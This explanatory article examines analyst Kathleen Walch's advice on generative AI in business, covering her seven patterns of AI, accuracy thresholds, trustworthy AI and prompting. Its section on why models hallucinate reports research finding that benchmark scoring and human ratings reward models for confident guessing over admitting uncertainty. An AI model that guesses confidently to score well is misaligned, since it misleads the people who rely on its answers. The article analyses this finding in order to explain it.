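# Kathleen Walch on generative AI and large language models in business

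## Who Kathleen Walch is and where she thinks generative AI is useful

Kathleen Walch is an analyst, podcast host and trainer who advises organisations on artificial intelligence (AI). She is director of AI engagement and community at the Project Management Institute (PMI), the professional body for project managers. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, much of her advice has been about generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or other content in response to a request. She speaks mainly to managers, many without a technical background, who have to use AI tools or run AI projects.

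Walch came to AI from marketing. According to her TechTarget author biography, *Kathleen Walch*, she took a marketing degree at Loyola University, managed direct-mail campaigns at Harte Hanks and founded HourlyBee, an online scheduling system for home services. In 2017 she and Ron Schmelzer founded Cognilytica, which began as a research, advisory and education firm covering the AI market. In *How to Succeed in Your First AI Project*, a June 2025 episode of the podcast What's the BUZZ?, she recalled that clients soon wanted help running AI projects and that no formal method existed. She and Schmelzer then developed one, the six-phase Cognitive Project Management for AI (CPMAI). They also hosted a podcast, AI Today, and Walch became a regular contributor to Forbes.

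PMI bought Cognilytica in September 2024. It took over the podcast, the training and the certification, and both founders joined its staff, as it announced in *Project Management Institute Leading the Transformation of the Project Management Profession* (2024). Walch and her employer therefore sell training and certification in the method she recommends. They do so openly, and PMI advertises the certificate just below her biography on its *AI Today* page. This is a reason to want outside evidence when she describes how many organisations use CPMAI or how well it works, but not a reason to reject her advice on, say, which task to hand to a chatbot first.

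### Her commentary since ChatGPT

Walch already had a framework for classifying uses of AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two days after the release, on 2 December 2022, she and Schmelzer explained Cognilytica's framework, which sorts AI uses into seven kinds, in *Seven Patterns of AI* (2022), a glossary episode of AI Today. *Generative AI & Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023), a 72-minute episode released on 30 August in their generative AI series, covers how the models work and how to instruct them. A series on prompting followed in 2024.

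The seven patterns stayed the same through all this. In the unsigned note for *Revisiting the Seven Patterns of AI in 2024*, Cognilytica introduced them in almost the same words as in 2022, as patterns that "seem to continuously show up" across uses.

From 2025 Walch speaks more often on her own. Her Forbes article "How Generative AI Is Changing The Way We Work" (3 August 2025, according to her Thinkers360 speaker profile, *Kathleen Walch*) opens with the workplace AI of a few years earlier: unhelpful chatbots, stiff writing assistants, and transcription tools that were perhaps 70% accurate at best. Her later Forbes pieces that year are more about management than tools. In them she asks whether an organisation should build a system at all (10 August), discusses what "AI-first" leadership means (27 September), and complains that companies adopt AI before they have identified a problem for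 it (4 November). In a February 2026 interview with QRP International, which promotes training and certification courses, she listed the uses of AI she thinks project managers neglect.

### How a large language model works

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce language by predicting what comes next. In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real fragment slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. When someone types a request, the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again.

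Most LLMs use a design called the transformer, in which the model weighs all the earlier fragments of text against one another when it predicts the next. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". After training a model to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which made it usable as a product.

This loop doesn't check whether a sentence is true, which is why LLMs make the false statements known as hallucinations. It also doesn't limit the model to chat. An LLM can attempt any task that people can write down as text along with its answer, such as translating a contract, sorting complaints or writing a program. Walch's framework requires her to assign LLMs to a single use, which is hard because they can attempt so many kinds of task.

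### The seven patterns

The patterns date from around 2018 or 2019. Walch explained in Pondering AI's *Critical Planning with Ron Schmelzer and Kathleen Walch* that clients kept getting stuck on whether a project counted as AI. Since no accepted definition existed, she and Schmelzer told them to ask what they were trying to do. She told The Digital Project Manager podcast in February 2025 that they had gone through "hundreds, if not thousands" of use cases to find the seven patterns, but did not describe how they sorted them.

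Most of the examples below are Walch's own.

| Pattern | What the system does | Business example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-personalisation | Builds a profile of each person and adapts to it | Marketing offers tailored to one customer |
| Recognition | Makes sense of images, sound and other unstructured data | Face recognition at a hotel check-in |
| Conversational | Lets people and machines exchange ordinary language | A postal chatbot that tracks packages |
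| Patterns and anomalies | Finds trends and outliers in large amounts of data | Fraud detection |
| Predictive analytics and decision support | Uses past and current data to help a person decide | Planning inventory in a supply chain |
| Autonomous systems | Acts with no person in the loop | A delivery robot |
| Goal-driven systems | Searches for the best solution, often by trial and error | Timing Pittsburgh's traffic lights to cut idling |

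Walch draws the patterns as a wheel so that none ranks above another, and a project may combine several. She does rank them by difficulty, and says the autonomous pattern is the hardest because it aims to remove the human.

The patterns are a sensible way to start a meeting. A team told "we want to spot fraudulent claims" can work out what data to look for and what success would look like, which it can't do from "we need AI." Problems arise when people use the patterns for more than that.

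### The OECD and the EU AI Act

In June 2025 Walch told What's the BUZZ? that she had presented to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards, in February 2020. She claimed that the OECD had since "adopted the seven patterns as their definition of AI" and that this definition was now in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

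The OECD's (2022) framework for classifying AI systems sorts what they do into seven tasks, six of which have a clear counterpart among Walch's patterns: recognition, event detection, forecasting, personalisation, interaction support and goal-driven optimisation. An endnote credits Cognilytica's research, and Walch is listed as a member of the working group.

According to the same endnote, however, the experts "modified, added and removed some tasks". They dropped the autonomous pattern and added reasoning with knowledge structures, as expert systems do in diagnosis or legal argument. They made autonomy a separate scale with four levels, from a system that only advises to one that acts without human involvement. This is arguably an improvement, since autonomy describes how a system acts, and a system that fits any of the other patterns could have more or less of it.

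The list belongs to one of five dimensions the OECD uses to describe an AI system, and is not a definition of AI. The other four dimensions are the system's effect on people and planet, its economic context, its data and its model. On its website, the OECD presents the whole framework as a tool to help policymakers classify applied AI systems. The OECD's definition of an AI system goes back to the AI principles it issued in 2019, before Walch gave her presentation.

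The claim about the Act has less support. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The seven patterns do not appear there. The connection to the OECD is in *Recital 12* of the Act, under which the definition should closely follow the work of international organisations. So the OECD influenced the law through its general definition, not through the list that draws on Cognilytica's work.

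The patterns are a list of purposes, which could hardly serve as a legal definition of AI. A spreadsheet formula that forecasts next month's sales fits the predictive analytics pattern, but nobody would call it AI. Lawmakers need a test that separates such a formula from a machine-learning model, and the patterns don't provide one. Walch says she and Schmelzer devised them to get away from arguments about definition. She can fairly claim that Cognilytica's research was a source for one part of an OECD framework, and that she contributed to the framework.

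### Where LLMs fit

Walch puts LLMs under the conversational pattern of AI because they let humans and machines communicate in human language, so she concludes that they do not suit every task. She told The Digital Project Manager in February 2025 that an LLM is "just one pattern of AI", that it cannot drive a vehicle, and that perhaps companies should not use it for hyper-personalised offers. In her view, people ask an LLM to do everything and then wonder why it fails at a maths problem. She added that machine reasoning did not yet exist. Models have improved considerably at mathematics and reasoning since early 2025.

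Her conclusion is right, but classifying LLMs under a pattern does not support it. In the interviews, a pattern is a purpose, meaning what a team is trying to do. An LLM is a technology that can serve many purposes. Walch and Schmelzer (2024) blur this distinction in *Understanding the Seven Patterns of AI*, where they define a pattern as "a structured approach" by which AI systems learn, decide or act, which sounds much more like a kind of technology.

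The OECD's experts also classified an LLM, but reached a different result. They assigned GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, four of their seven tasks when used in a creative-writing application: interaction support, recognition, personalisation and reasoning with knowledge structures. That looks generous for a writing tool of 2022, especially the reasoning task. Still, they didn't think even that early model fit a single task, and one of the tasks they chose was personalisation, a use Walch advises against. The EU legislators went further and gave such models their own category, general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission's text describes as able to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

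Walch sometimes talks this way as well. When asked in June 2025 what book AI would be, she answered "Jack of All Trades and Master of None", and said this was especially true of generative AI, which she thinks gives shallow answers unless the user prompts well. That title would not fit a tool that does only one of seven things. In the same conversation, she praised people who use an LLM through a whole piece of work, from brainstorming a presentation to building the slides and sending them out for review.

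The fix is to classify the application rather than the model. The same LLM is conversational when it answers customers, does recognition when it sorts their complaints by type, and does something close to personalisation when it rewrites a report for the finance director. The OECD's testing gives some support for this approach. It asked the public to classify seven AI systems and received 151 complete responses. Answers about a system's task were 78% consistent on average, among the higher figures in the survey. Answers were less consistent for general systems such as voice assistants than for specific ones such as credit scoring, and the OECD concluded that its framework works best on specific applications.

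On this reading, Walch's warning still holds, but for more ordinary reasons. A car needs fast, dependable control from sensor data, and a model that writes text one fragment at a time is poorly suited to that. A stock forecast from five years of sales figures may need only a small statistical model, which costs much less.

### Choosing a use

Her advice on choosing uses for generative AI is more practical and does not depend on the patterns. In the February 2025 interview, she told project managers to write down their pain points and identify which ones generative AI could easily relieve. She also suggested separating the tasks they enjoy from those they dislike, so that they do not automate the work they enjoy.

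Walch also prefers to use generative AI for work that recurs daily or weekly, above all messages to stakeholders, where the same news has to become a short summary for executives, a fuller note for the team and a different version for customers. Taking meeting minutes and drafting a project charter (the document that formally sets a project up) are the stock examples, but a manager writes a charter only about once per project. Her preference differs slightly from the marketing of her employer, PMI, which was promoting charter drafting as a feature of its AI assistant, Infinity, when it bought Cognilytica.

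How often a task recurs is a good first test, but it leaves out the time spent checking the output. Suppose a model saves four hours on a charter after checking, and fifteen minutes on each weekly update before checking. Over a forty-week project the updates save ten hours, so Walch's preference for frequent tasks looks right. But if each update takes ten minutes to check, the saving drops to three hours and twenty minutes, less than for the charter. The rule therefore works best when the writer already knows the facts and can spot mistakes quickly. Stakeholder messages usually meet that condition, which may be why the example is persuasive. Recurring tasks also give people practice, and Walch sees little risk in trying, since a bad prompt only means trying again.

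Walch also says that some problems need no AI. "Sometimes you can have straight automation," she told What's the BUZZ?, and sometimes ordinary code will do. By automation she means software that repeats fixed steps. It is very useful but, in her terms, not intelligent, because a person has to step in when a form's fields change or an odd case turns up. People also stay in charge of work that AI assists. Walch calls this augmented intelligence, meaning AI that helps people do their jobs and does not replace them.

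She lacks a good test for telling these cases apart. She says to ask whether a project falls under one or more of the seven patterns and, if it does, to go ahead. Her favourite success story shows how little this procedure rules out. She says the US Postal Service wanted fewer calls to its call centres, so it built a chatbot that answered only the most common question, where a package was, and saw a positive return, though she gives no figures. The project qualifies because it fits the conversational pattern. Yet finding a package from its tracking number is a database lookup that ordinary code handles well, and AI is needed only to understand a customer who asks in free-form language. A web page with a box for the number would meet much of the same demand. To choose between them, a manager has to compare the cost and results of the AI system with those of the plainest alternative, and checking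 a project against the patterns doesn't involve that comparison.

Her most recent list has the same gap. In QRP International's *PMI and AI* (2026), Walch named five underused applications in project management: predicting risks from past projects, adjusting resources as conditions change, drawing insights from large numbers of project documents, writing status reports for different readers, and finding gaps or contradictions in requirements. LLMs obviously suit the three that are mainly reading and writing. Risk prediction and resource planning depend on good historical data, which many organisations do not have, and may need other kinds of model. Walch said predicting risks "can dramatically reduce project failures" but cited no project where it had. Status reports are the safest of the five to try first, and are the same weekly messages she was recommending a year earlier.

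## Hallucination, reliability and trustworthy AI

Someone who uses an LLM to draft a weekly status report can catch its mistakes, but a customer who asks a chatbot about a refund usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

Walch warns that generative AI's answers can be shallow or inaccurate. In her "Jack of All Trades" remark, she told What's the BUZZ? in June 2025 that without better prompts, the answer is only "one inch deep". In February 2025 she told The Digital Project Manager that people sometimes skip testing and then wonder why a system is "hallucinating and giving terrible results".

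A better prompt can make hallucination more likely, because it often asks for particulars that a model can easily invent, such as dates, clause numbers or the names of earlier cases. A model is less likely to make a serious mistake in a vague paragraph about refund law.

Walch and Schmelzer discussed the technology's weaknesses in October 2023, in AI Today Podcast's *The Drawbacks and Challenges of Generative AI*. The unsigned note for another episode in the series, *How to Avoid Getting Screwed with Generative AI*, lists the dangers of relying too much on the technology, building it into systems where it doesn't belong, and accepting low or free prices that later rise. The warning about prices applies to most software. To avoid building a model into an unsuitable system, a business has to know how often the model will be wrong and what each mistake will cost.

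### Why LLMs hallucinate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation of why an LLM states a falsehood when it could say "I don't know". The lack of any check for truth doesn't explain this by itself.

The first is about the initial training on text. Suppose the year a small supplier was founded appears only once in the training data. No pattern in the language distinguishes the true year from other plausible ones, so the model will sometimes give the wrong year. Kalai and colleagues treat this as an ordinary classification error and argue that a system that can't tell false statements from facts will generate some false ones.

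The second part is about tests. Developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing the supplier's founding year correctly therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average (0.2 minus 0.8), and declining would score better. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. They argue that adding hallucination tests won't solve the problem while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

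Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The paper names only one benchmark, WildBench, that gives partial credit for uncertainty, but even its scoring guide suggests a lower mark for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

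In a joint interview with Walch on PMI's podcast Projectified, recorded after PMI bought Cognilytica, Schmelzer called hallucination a matter of scope. He advised keeping models to the tasks and data that their training covered well, because problems grow as people go beyond them.

The founding-year example shows why this advice should help, but the advice is hard to follow. A company that buys access to an LLM usually can't inspect the training data, so it doesn't know where the safe scope ends. The facts it most needs, such as today's price or a customer's balance, were never in that data, so somebody has to supply them with the question.

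More practically, a narrow scope makes testing possible. A team can write a test that covers most of what people will ask a parcel-tracking chatbot, but can't do so for a chatbot that answers anything.

### Setting an accuracy threshold

Walch's most useful statement about reliability is that a probabilistic model will never be 100% accurate, so an organisation has to decide, before declaring success, how accurate it must be in each use. The reporter Mary K. Pratt paraphrased this statement in TechTarget's *How to effectively manage AI projects in 12 steps* in October 2024. In the same article, Walch counted a tool that makes more errors than its owner can tolerate as one kind of project failure.

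Her conclusion is right, but the word "probabilistic" does little to support it. Schmelzer said in the Projectified interview that the same input to such a system may not give the same output. Developers can remove much of this variation by having the software always pick the most probable fragment, but the model will then repeat its mistakes. A 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues supports her better. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), they showed that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every possible input, but the proof does not give the error rate for any particular job, such as reading invoices.

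Here is an invented example of how a company could set a threshold. Its LLM answers 10,000 customer questions a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Human review costs $1 per answer and catches 90% of the mistakes. The table compares a use in which a mistake costs $40 with one in which it costs $500.

| | Mistake costs $40 | Mistake costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost with no review | $8,000 | $100,000 |
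| Monthly cost of reviewing every answer, including missed mistakes | $10,800 | $20,000 |
| Error rate above which review pays for itself | 2.8% | 0.2% |

Review saves money when the error rate, multiplied by the share of mistakes reviewers catch and the cost of a mistake, exceeds the cost of checking one answer. A model with a 2% error rate in both uses can therefore work unsupervised in the first but needs a reviewer in the second. The number of answers changes the amount of money at stake but doesn't affect the threshold.

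The company also has to measure the error rate, which takes more than a quick trial. If it checks 200 answers and finds four mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 5%, a range that includes the 2.8% threshold. With forty mistakes in 2,000 answers, the range narrows to about 1.4% to 2.7%.

When comparing models, the company should avoid the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Suppose that out of 100 questions, one model gets 90 right and 10 wrong, while another gets 85 right and 2 wrong and refers the other 13 to staff. The first scores higher by the usual measure, the share of correct answers. But if a mistake costs $40 and a referral costs $4, mistakes and referrals cost $400 with the first model and $132 with the second.

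The second model is possible only if it has a usable sign of when it is likely to be wrong. The evidence on this is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites findings that larger models can estimate reasonably well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are correct, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overconfident. A company should test this on its own questions before it relies on a model to select which ones to pass on.

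### Machine reasoning and consistency

In February 2025, Walch described a five-level pyramid to The Digital Project Manager, with data at the bottom, followed by information (such as dashboards), knowledge, understanding and wisdom. She placed machine learning at the knowledge level and machine reasoning at the understanding level, which she said AI had not reached.

This was debatable even then. The month before, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that came up in the same conversation, had released a model that worked through problems in written steps before answering. By late 2026 her claim was clearly out of date. AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Every step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones, and for some of these proofs a separate program checked each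 step. If that isn't reasoning, Walch would need to say what is, and the pyramid doesn't include a test for it. But she also said in the interview that AI was changing extremely fast and might look different after one more breakthrough.

Models have also developed much less evenly than the pyramid's shape suggests, without mastering all the lower levels before reaching the higher ones. They were consistently weak on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short-answer questions on visual tasks that people can do easily, from reading text in images to tracking objects. So a model that can prove a theorem may still misread a chart in a sales report.

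A model may also get a question right once and wrong the next time, since the same input can produce different outputs. A demonstration usually shows one attempt at each question, while customers will ask the same thing many times in different words. A company can test for consistency cheaply by taking fifty real questions, writing several versions of each, and counting how many of the fifty the model answers correctly in every version.

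These weaknesses support Walch's general concern with reliability better than her pyramid does. They also suggest that a manager in 2026 has more reason to worry about whether a model will consistently get a simple task right than about whether it can reason, which was the worry Walch raised in February 2025.

### Agents

Consistency matters even more for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps to reach a given goal. An agent that completes each step correctly 97% of the time and cannot notice or repair its mistakes will get through twenty steps without an error only about 54% of the time. This is a simplified case, since real agents can often check their work and try again, but it shows why good answers in a chat window don't guarantee a dependable agent.

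In the Projectified interview, Schmelzer predicted that 2025 would be "the year of agentic AI". In June that year, Walch told What's the BUZZ? that she had not seen agents adopted as widely as the hype suggested, although PMI was planning to add them to its own assistant.

The available figures support her, at least for 2025. *Getting AI Right in Your Organization*, from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, cites Census Bureau data showing that fewer than one in five US companies had adopted AI of any kind by the end of that year. The share using agents can't have been higher, since agents are a form of AI. But these data count a corner shop and a bank equally, and the same article describes leading companies that use agents to run entire business processes. Walch's remark fits the typical company much better than it fits those.

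The evidence for 2026 is less clear. In July, Hale (2026) reported in *Many companies are struggling to fully trust AI at work* that lack of trust had become the biggest barrier to AI, especially when no human was involved. This may slow adoption, but some companies use tools they don't fully trust. Agents are also hard to count in surveys. Walch pointed out in 2025 that the industry had no accepted definition of them, and that some run in the background without users knowing.

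### What Walch means by trustworthy AI

In *A Framework for Trustworthy AI*, Schmelzer and Walch (2025) respond to unreliable systems with a set of principles for trustworthy AI. They divide these into five layers, which they say they drew from more than 60 existing frameworks, standards and guidance documents. Ethical AI covers fairness and avoiding harm, and responsible AI covers accountability, human oversight and privacy. Transparent AI means being open about how a system works and what data it uses. Governed AI adds policies, audits and security, and explainable AI means that people can find out why a system reached a decision.

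The unsigned note for AI Today Podcast's *The Layers of Trustworthy AI Revisited* (2024) shows that Cognilytica was teaching the same five layers before it joined PMI. The motive, according to an earlier note for AI Today Podcast's *Why are trustworthy, ethical and responsible AI systems necessary?* (2023), is that once people lose trust in a system, it is "almost impossible to gain back". According to both notes, trustworthy AI has to be more than a policy statement or a press release.

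The framework only partly meets that standard. It lists 36 principles under the five layers, and none comes with a test or a pass mark, though many could. The table takes one principle from each layer and adds an example of a check that a business could run on an LLM. These checks are not part of the framework.

| Layer | Principle | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Find and reduce harmful bias | Submit the same complaint under different names and compare the replies |
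| Responsible | Keep humans in the loop | Plant known mistakes among the answers and count how many reviewers catch |
| Transparent | Disclose the use of AI | Use the service as a customer and see whether a notice appears before the first answer |
| Governed | Make decisions traceable | Pick an answer from last month and try to recover the request, the model version and the reviewer |
| Explainable | Show which data led to a decision | Ask for the source of each claim and check that it supports the claim |

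The explainability check uses sources because an LLM's explanation of its answer is also generated text, which may sound sensible without describing how the model produced the answer. A source that a person can open and read is better evidence.

Customers can't satisfy some principles on their own. Schmelzer and Walch ask for openness about training data, but a company that rents an LLM can disclose only what the developer tells it. Principles can also conflict. To trace an answer from last month, a business has to keep records of what people typed, and those records may contain the personal data that the responsible layer is meant to protect. The framework doesn't specify which principle takes priority. A sensible compromise is to keep the records for a fixed time and limit who can read them.

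In the February 2025 interview, Walch raised data privacy, governance and the choice between internal and external systems. Before anyone uses an external LLM, a company can check the contract for how long the provider keeps requests and whether it trains models on them, then tell staff which kinds of data they may enter.

### Human review

Walch told What's the BUZZ? in June 2025 that a human "should always be in the loop". Taken literally, this conflicts with her own framework for classifying AI uses, which includes autonomous systems whose purpose is to remove the human. It would also make a company pay for review in the $40 example above, where checking costs more than it saves. She and Schmelzer stated the rule better in an article two months earlier, which called for human oversight "especially in high-stakes scenarios".

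Having a person review the AI's output doesn't guarantee that mistakes get caught. Luv Tulsidas, the founder of an AI company, told TechTarget that the reviewer needs the right expertise, and that even an expert may start approving answers without reading them after several hundred good ones. PA Consulting recommends tracking how often people override the AI. This is worth doing, but a low override rate could mean either that the model is good or that the reviewers have stopped paying attention. Planting known mistakes helps the company tell which is true and measure the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, which the threshold calculation needs.

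In August 2025 Walch argued in Forbes that leaders should ask "Should we?" before "Can we?". Leaders can easily answer yes, particularly if they have already announced an AI strategy. The question becomes a real check if they have to write down, before anyone builds the system, whom it could harm and what error rate would stop the launch. Someone also needs the authority to stop it. An analysis from the University of Notre Dame similarly describes accountability as having individuals who are clearly given authority over ethical outcomes in their area and expected to take responsibility for them. The person who can stop the launch should also have the checks repeated afterwards, since Walch (2025), in *Why your AI projects keep failing*, warns that an unmonitored system may lose both accuracy and trustworthiness.

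## Prompting skills and the effect on jobs

Many employees type requests into AI systems every day, though most will never launch one. Walch and Schmelzer covered prompt engineering, the skill of writing these requests, in a six-part series on their podcast from 10 April to 8 May 2024. The advice below comes from the unsigned episode notes, so it is attributed to both of them.

### The 2024 prompting series

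The series opened with prompt patterns, which are formulas the user fills in. In the basic pattern, according to AI Today, the user asks the model to act in a role, perform a task and respond in a format. For example, instead of typing "summarise this meeting", a manager could ask the model to act as a project manager, list the decisions and put them in a table with an owner for each.

Prompt chaining splits a large task into smaller prompts and feeds the output of one into the next. The notes recommend it for long documents, research and programming, or whenever a model struggles to do everything in one step. They also list several other techniques under chaining. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to work through a problem step by step. Self-consistency means collecting several answers and keeping the most common one. In a "flipped interaction", the model asks the user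 questions before it answers.

Custom instructions save users from repeating themselves. In 2024, users could enter in ChatGPT's settings what the model should know about them and how it should respond, and the software sent this text with every new chat. AI Today's *Prompt Engineering Best Practices* put the limit at about 1,500 characters. One drawback is that two colleagues with different settings can send the same prompt and get different results.

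The episode on plugins is the most outdated. Plugins connected a model to outside software so it could look up current information or run calculations. OpenAI stopped supporting them in ChatGPT on 9 April 2024, fifteen days before the episode came out. Chatbots now use built-in tools and connectors for similar purposes, such as searching the web, running code and opening company files.

"Hack and track" is the hosts' name for experimenting with prompts and keeping a shared spreadsheet of what works. AI Today's *Prompt Engineering Best Practices* (2024) suggests recording the task, the prompt pattern, the model, the date the prompt was last used, any chaining, and perhaps who wrote it. The date and model matter because models keep changing, and a prompt that worked in spring may do worse by autumn.

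### A worked example

In this invented illustration, a project manager has four pages of meeting minutes and needs to update an executive sponsor, the project team and a customer. She chains four prompts:

1. List every date, cost, decision and open problem in the minutes, with the sentence each one came from.
2. Using only that list, pick out what each of the three readers needs to know or decide.
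3. Write 100 words for the sponsor, a page for the team, and a short note for the customer that leaves out costs.
4. Compare every date and figure in the three drafts with the list, and report any that differ.

She reads the first list before going on, because a mistake there would spread to all three drafts. It gives the launch date as 3 March. The minutes mention that date, but also record that a late supplier has pushed the launch to 17 March. She adds a line to the first prompt telling the model to flag any date that replaces another, runs the prompt again and gets the right date. The fourth prompt wouldn't have caught this, since the drafts would have matched the faulty list.

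Her entry in the log might look like this. The last two rows are additions to the podcast's fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Weekly update for three readers |
| Pattern | Task and format, no role |
| Model | Company chatbot, October 2026 version |
| Date last used | 4 December 2026 |
| Chaining | Four prompts, with a human check after the first |
| Author | Project office |
| Result | One wrong date on the first run, none on the second; 15 minutes with checking |
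| What changed | Told the model to flag dates that replace earlier ones |

The extra rows matter because people don't necessarily learn from practice alone. *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026) reviews research from 2023 which found that non-experts often prompted by trial and error and didn't work out why an attempt had failed. A log that keeps only the successes doesn't help people work that out either.

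### Communication skills and the cost of failure

The series ended with soft skills. According to AI Today, prompting draws on communication, planning, creativity and critical thinking, and does not use "hard skills" such as programming, mathematics and data engineering. Walch made a similar case to The Digital Project Manager in February 2025, adding that a model can help people write more clearly and that those who write clearly get more from the model.

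There is decent support for this. The Wharton researcher Ethan Mollick told SHRM, the professional body for human resources, that models respond best to ordinary human speech. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reported an experiment with image generators in which about half of the improvement from a model upgrade came from users changing their prompts, which they did without formal training.

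But "no use at all" is too strong. In *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh (2026) compared bare prompts with prompts that specified a role or rules, the context and the answer format. Coding scores rose most, from 4.67 to 7.83 on an eight-point scale, because the fuller prompt included the programming language, the constraints and the expected output. Someone who has never programmed may not know which constraints to include, or whether the resulting code is safe to run. Communication skills help people say what they want, but people also need to know the subject.

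Walch also sees prompting as an easy way to learn, because people can redo a bad prompt and, as she told What's the BUZZ? in June 2025, experiment without waiting for a data team or the IT department. People can replace a dull first draft in a minute, but trying again doesn't help with a convincing mistake that nobody notices, and it doesn't take back a customer's private details once they are in a prompt. Sharing private data this way is common. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that workers admitted feeding confidential data to public AI tools.

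### Does the wording still matter?

In her February 2025 interview, Walch said that "sometimes just tweaking one word really makes a big difference". Newer experiments suggest that with strong models, the information in a prompt usually matters more than its style.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts: a plain request for the answer, an elaborate prompt that cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and gave a method for eliminating wrong answers, and a request for only a single letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three. The best models scored 97% to 99%, which left little room to improve, but the two smallest scored only about 57% to 63%, and the elaborate prompt didn't reliably help them either.

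Ku's prompts all contained the full question, so the model had everything it needed, but Ghosh's bare prompts left out a lot. For example, "Plan a vacation in Europe" gave no budget, dates or interests. Adding context, a format, and either a role or rules raised the average score from 5.67 to 7.50 out of 8 across summarising, planning, explaining and coding. Ghosh's study was small, with four tasks and three chatbots, and the people who ran the prompts also judged the answers. It also didn't test the three additions separately. A budget would plausibly improve a holiday plan, but it is less clear why telling the model that it is a travel agent would.

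The effect of a prompting technique also depends on the model. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) had six models write 218 Python functions using five prompting techniques. The benefit of structured prompts shrank or turned negative from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but the newer of two Alibaba models still gained substantially from worked examples. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the specific results matter less than the general finding that a technique can stop working after an upgrade.

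Some results point the other way. In *PRIME* (2026), a structured prompt raised average accuracy on algorithmic reasoning tasks from 37.4% to 90.0%, with the largest relative gain in the smallest model. A company that runs a small model to save money may therefore have to put more work into its prompts. *PILAPS* (2026), a November test of whether eight models grasp what speakers imply, found that rewording prompts had no overall effect, but that phrasing still mattered when prompts asked for a particular kind of reasoning. Rewording can also change individual answers without changing the average. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and that it was hard to predict which.

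For the podcast series, this evidence favours the task and format parts of a prompt pattern over the role. Models now largely do chain-of-thought reasoning without being prompted to. Ku found that turning off this built-in reasoning lowered performance by up to eight percentage points, while self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over five answers, made no meaningful difference. In Ghosh's study, flipped interaction did better than a bare prompt but worse than a full one, and took nearly twice as many turns. It suits people who don't know what to include in a prompt.

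Chaining is harder to judge. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) advised that users needed to break tasks down explicitly even for capable agents such as Claude Code. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so this is now a weaker reason for chaining. A better reason is that a person can check the work between steps, as with the launch date in the example. The advice about the log has held up best, because it is the only advice in the series based on the expectation that the rest will go out of date.

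### Observers, taskers, early adopters and leapers

Walch thinks attitude holds people back more than technique does. On What's the BUZZ? in June 2025, she described four kinds of worker. Observers watch others use AI. Taskers, who she said are a large majority, use it for parts of their work, such as brainstorming an article they then write themselves. Early adopters embrace every new technology, from virtual reality to blockchain. Leapers use AI through a whole workflow, and she said courage sets them apart more than technical skill does.

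Schmelzer gave The Digital Project Manager his own version, which he said came from a keynote at a PMI event and from watching people try to make AI work. He defined a leaper differently, as someone who rethinks the job itself. In Walch's example, a person makes a presentation with a model's help from start to finish. This could save hours, but it adds AI to each step of the old process. A leaper in Schmelzer's sense might ask whether the presentation is needed.

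Neither of them offered data on how many people fall into each group. Salesforce did collect some in 2024, in a survey of 5,000 full-time desk workers, and sorted them into five groups:

| Group | Share | Attitude and use |
|---|---|---|
| Maximalists | 30% | Use AI several times a week and talk about it |
| Undergrounds | 20% | Use it often but hesitate to tell colleagues |
| Rebels | 19% | Avoid it and think its use unfair |
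| Superfans | 16% | Admire it but don't yet make the most of it |
| Observers | 16% | Have not yet brought it into their work |

The survey doesn't separate taskers from leapers, so it can't confirm Walch's claim about which group is the majority. It does show two things her list leaves out. Some people who avoid AI object to it, and courage won't change their minds. A fifth of desk workers often used AI but didn't want their colleagues to know.

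### Why staff hide their use of AI

Andreas Welsch, who hosts What's the BUZZ?, suggested to Walch that employees fear looking lazy or incompetent. She agreed about laziness and added that someone who saves three hours a day may seem not to be working, or may get more work.

The fear of looking lazy is realistic. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four Duke University experiments with more than 4,400 people, in which participants rated employees who used AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other help. The fear of extra work is realistic too, because employees gain nothing by mentioning that they finished early if the reward is another assignment.

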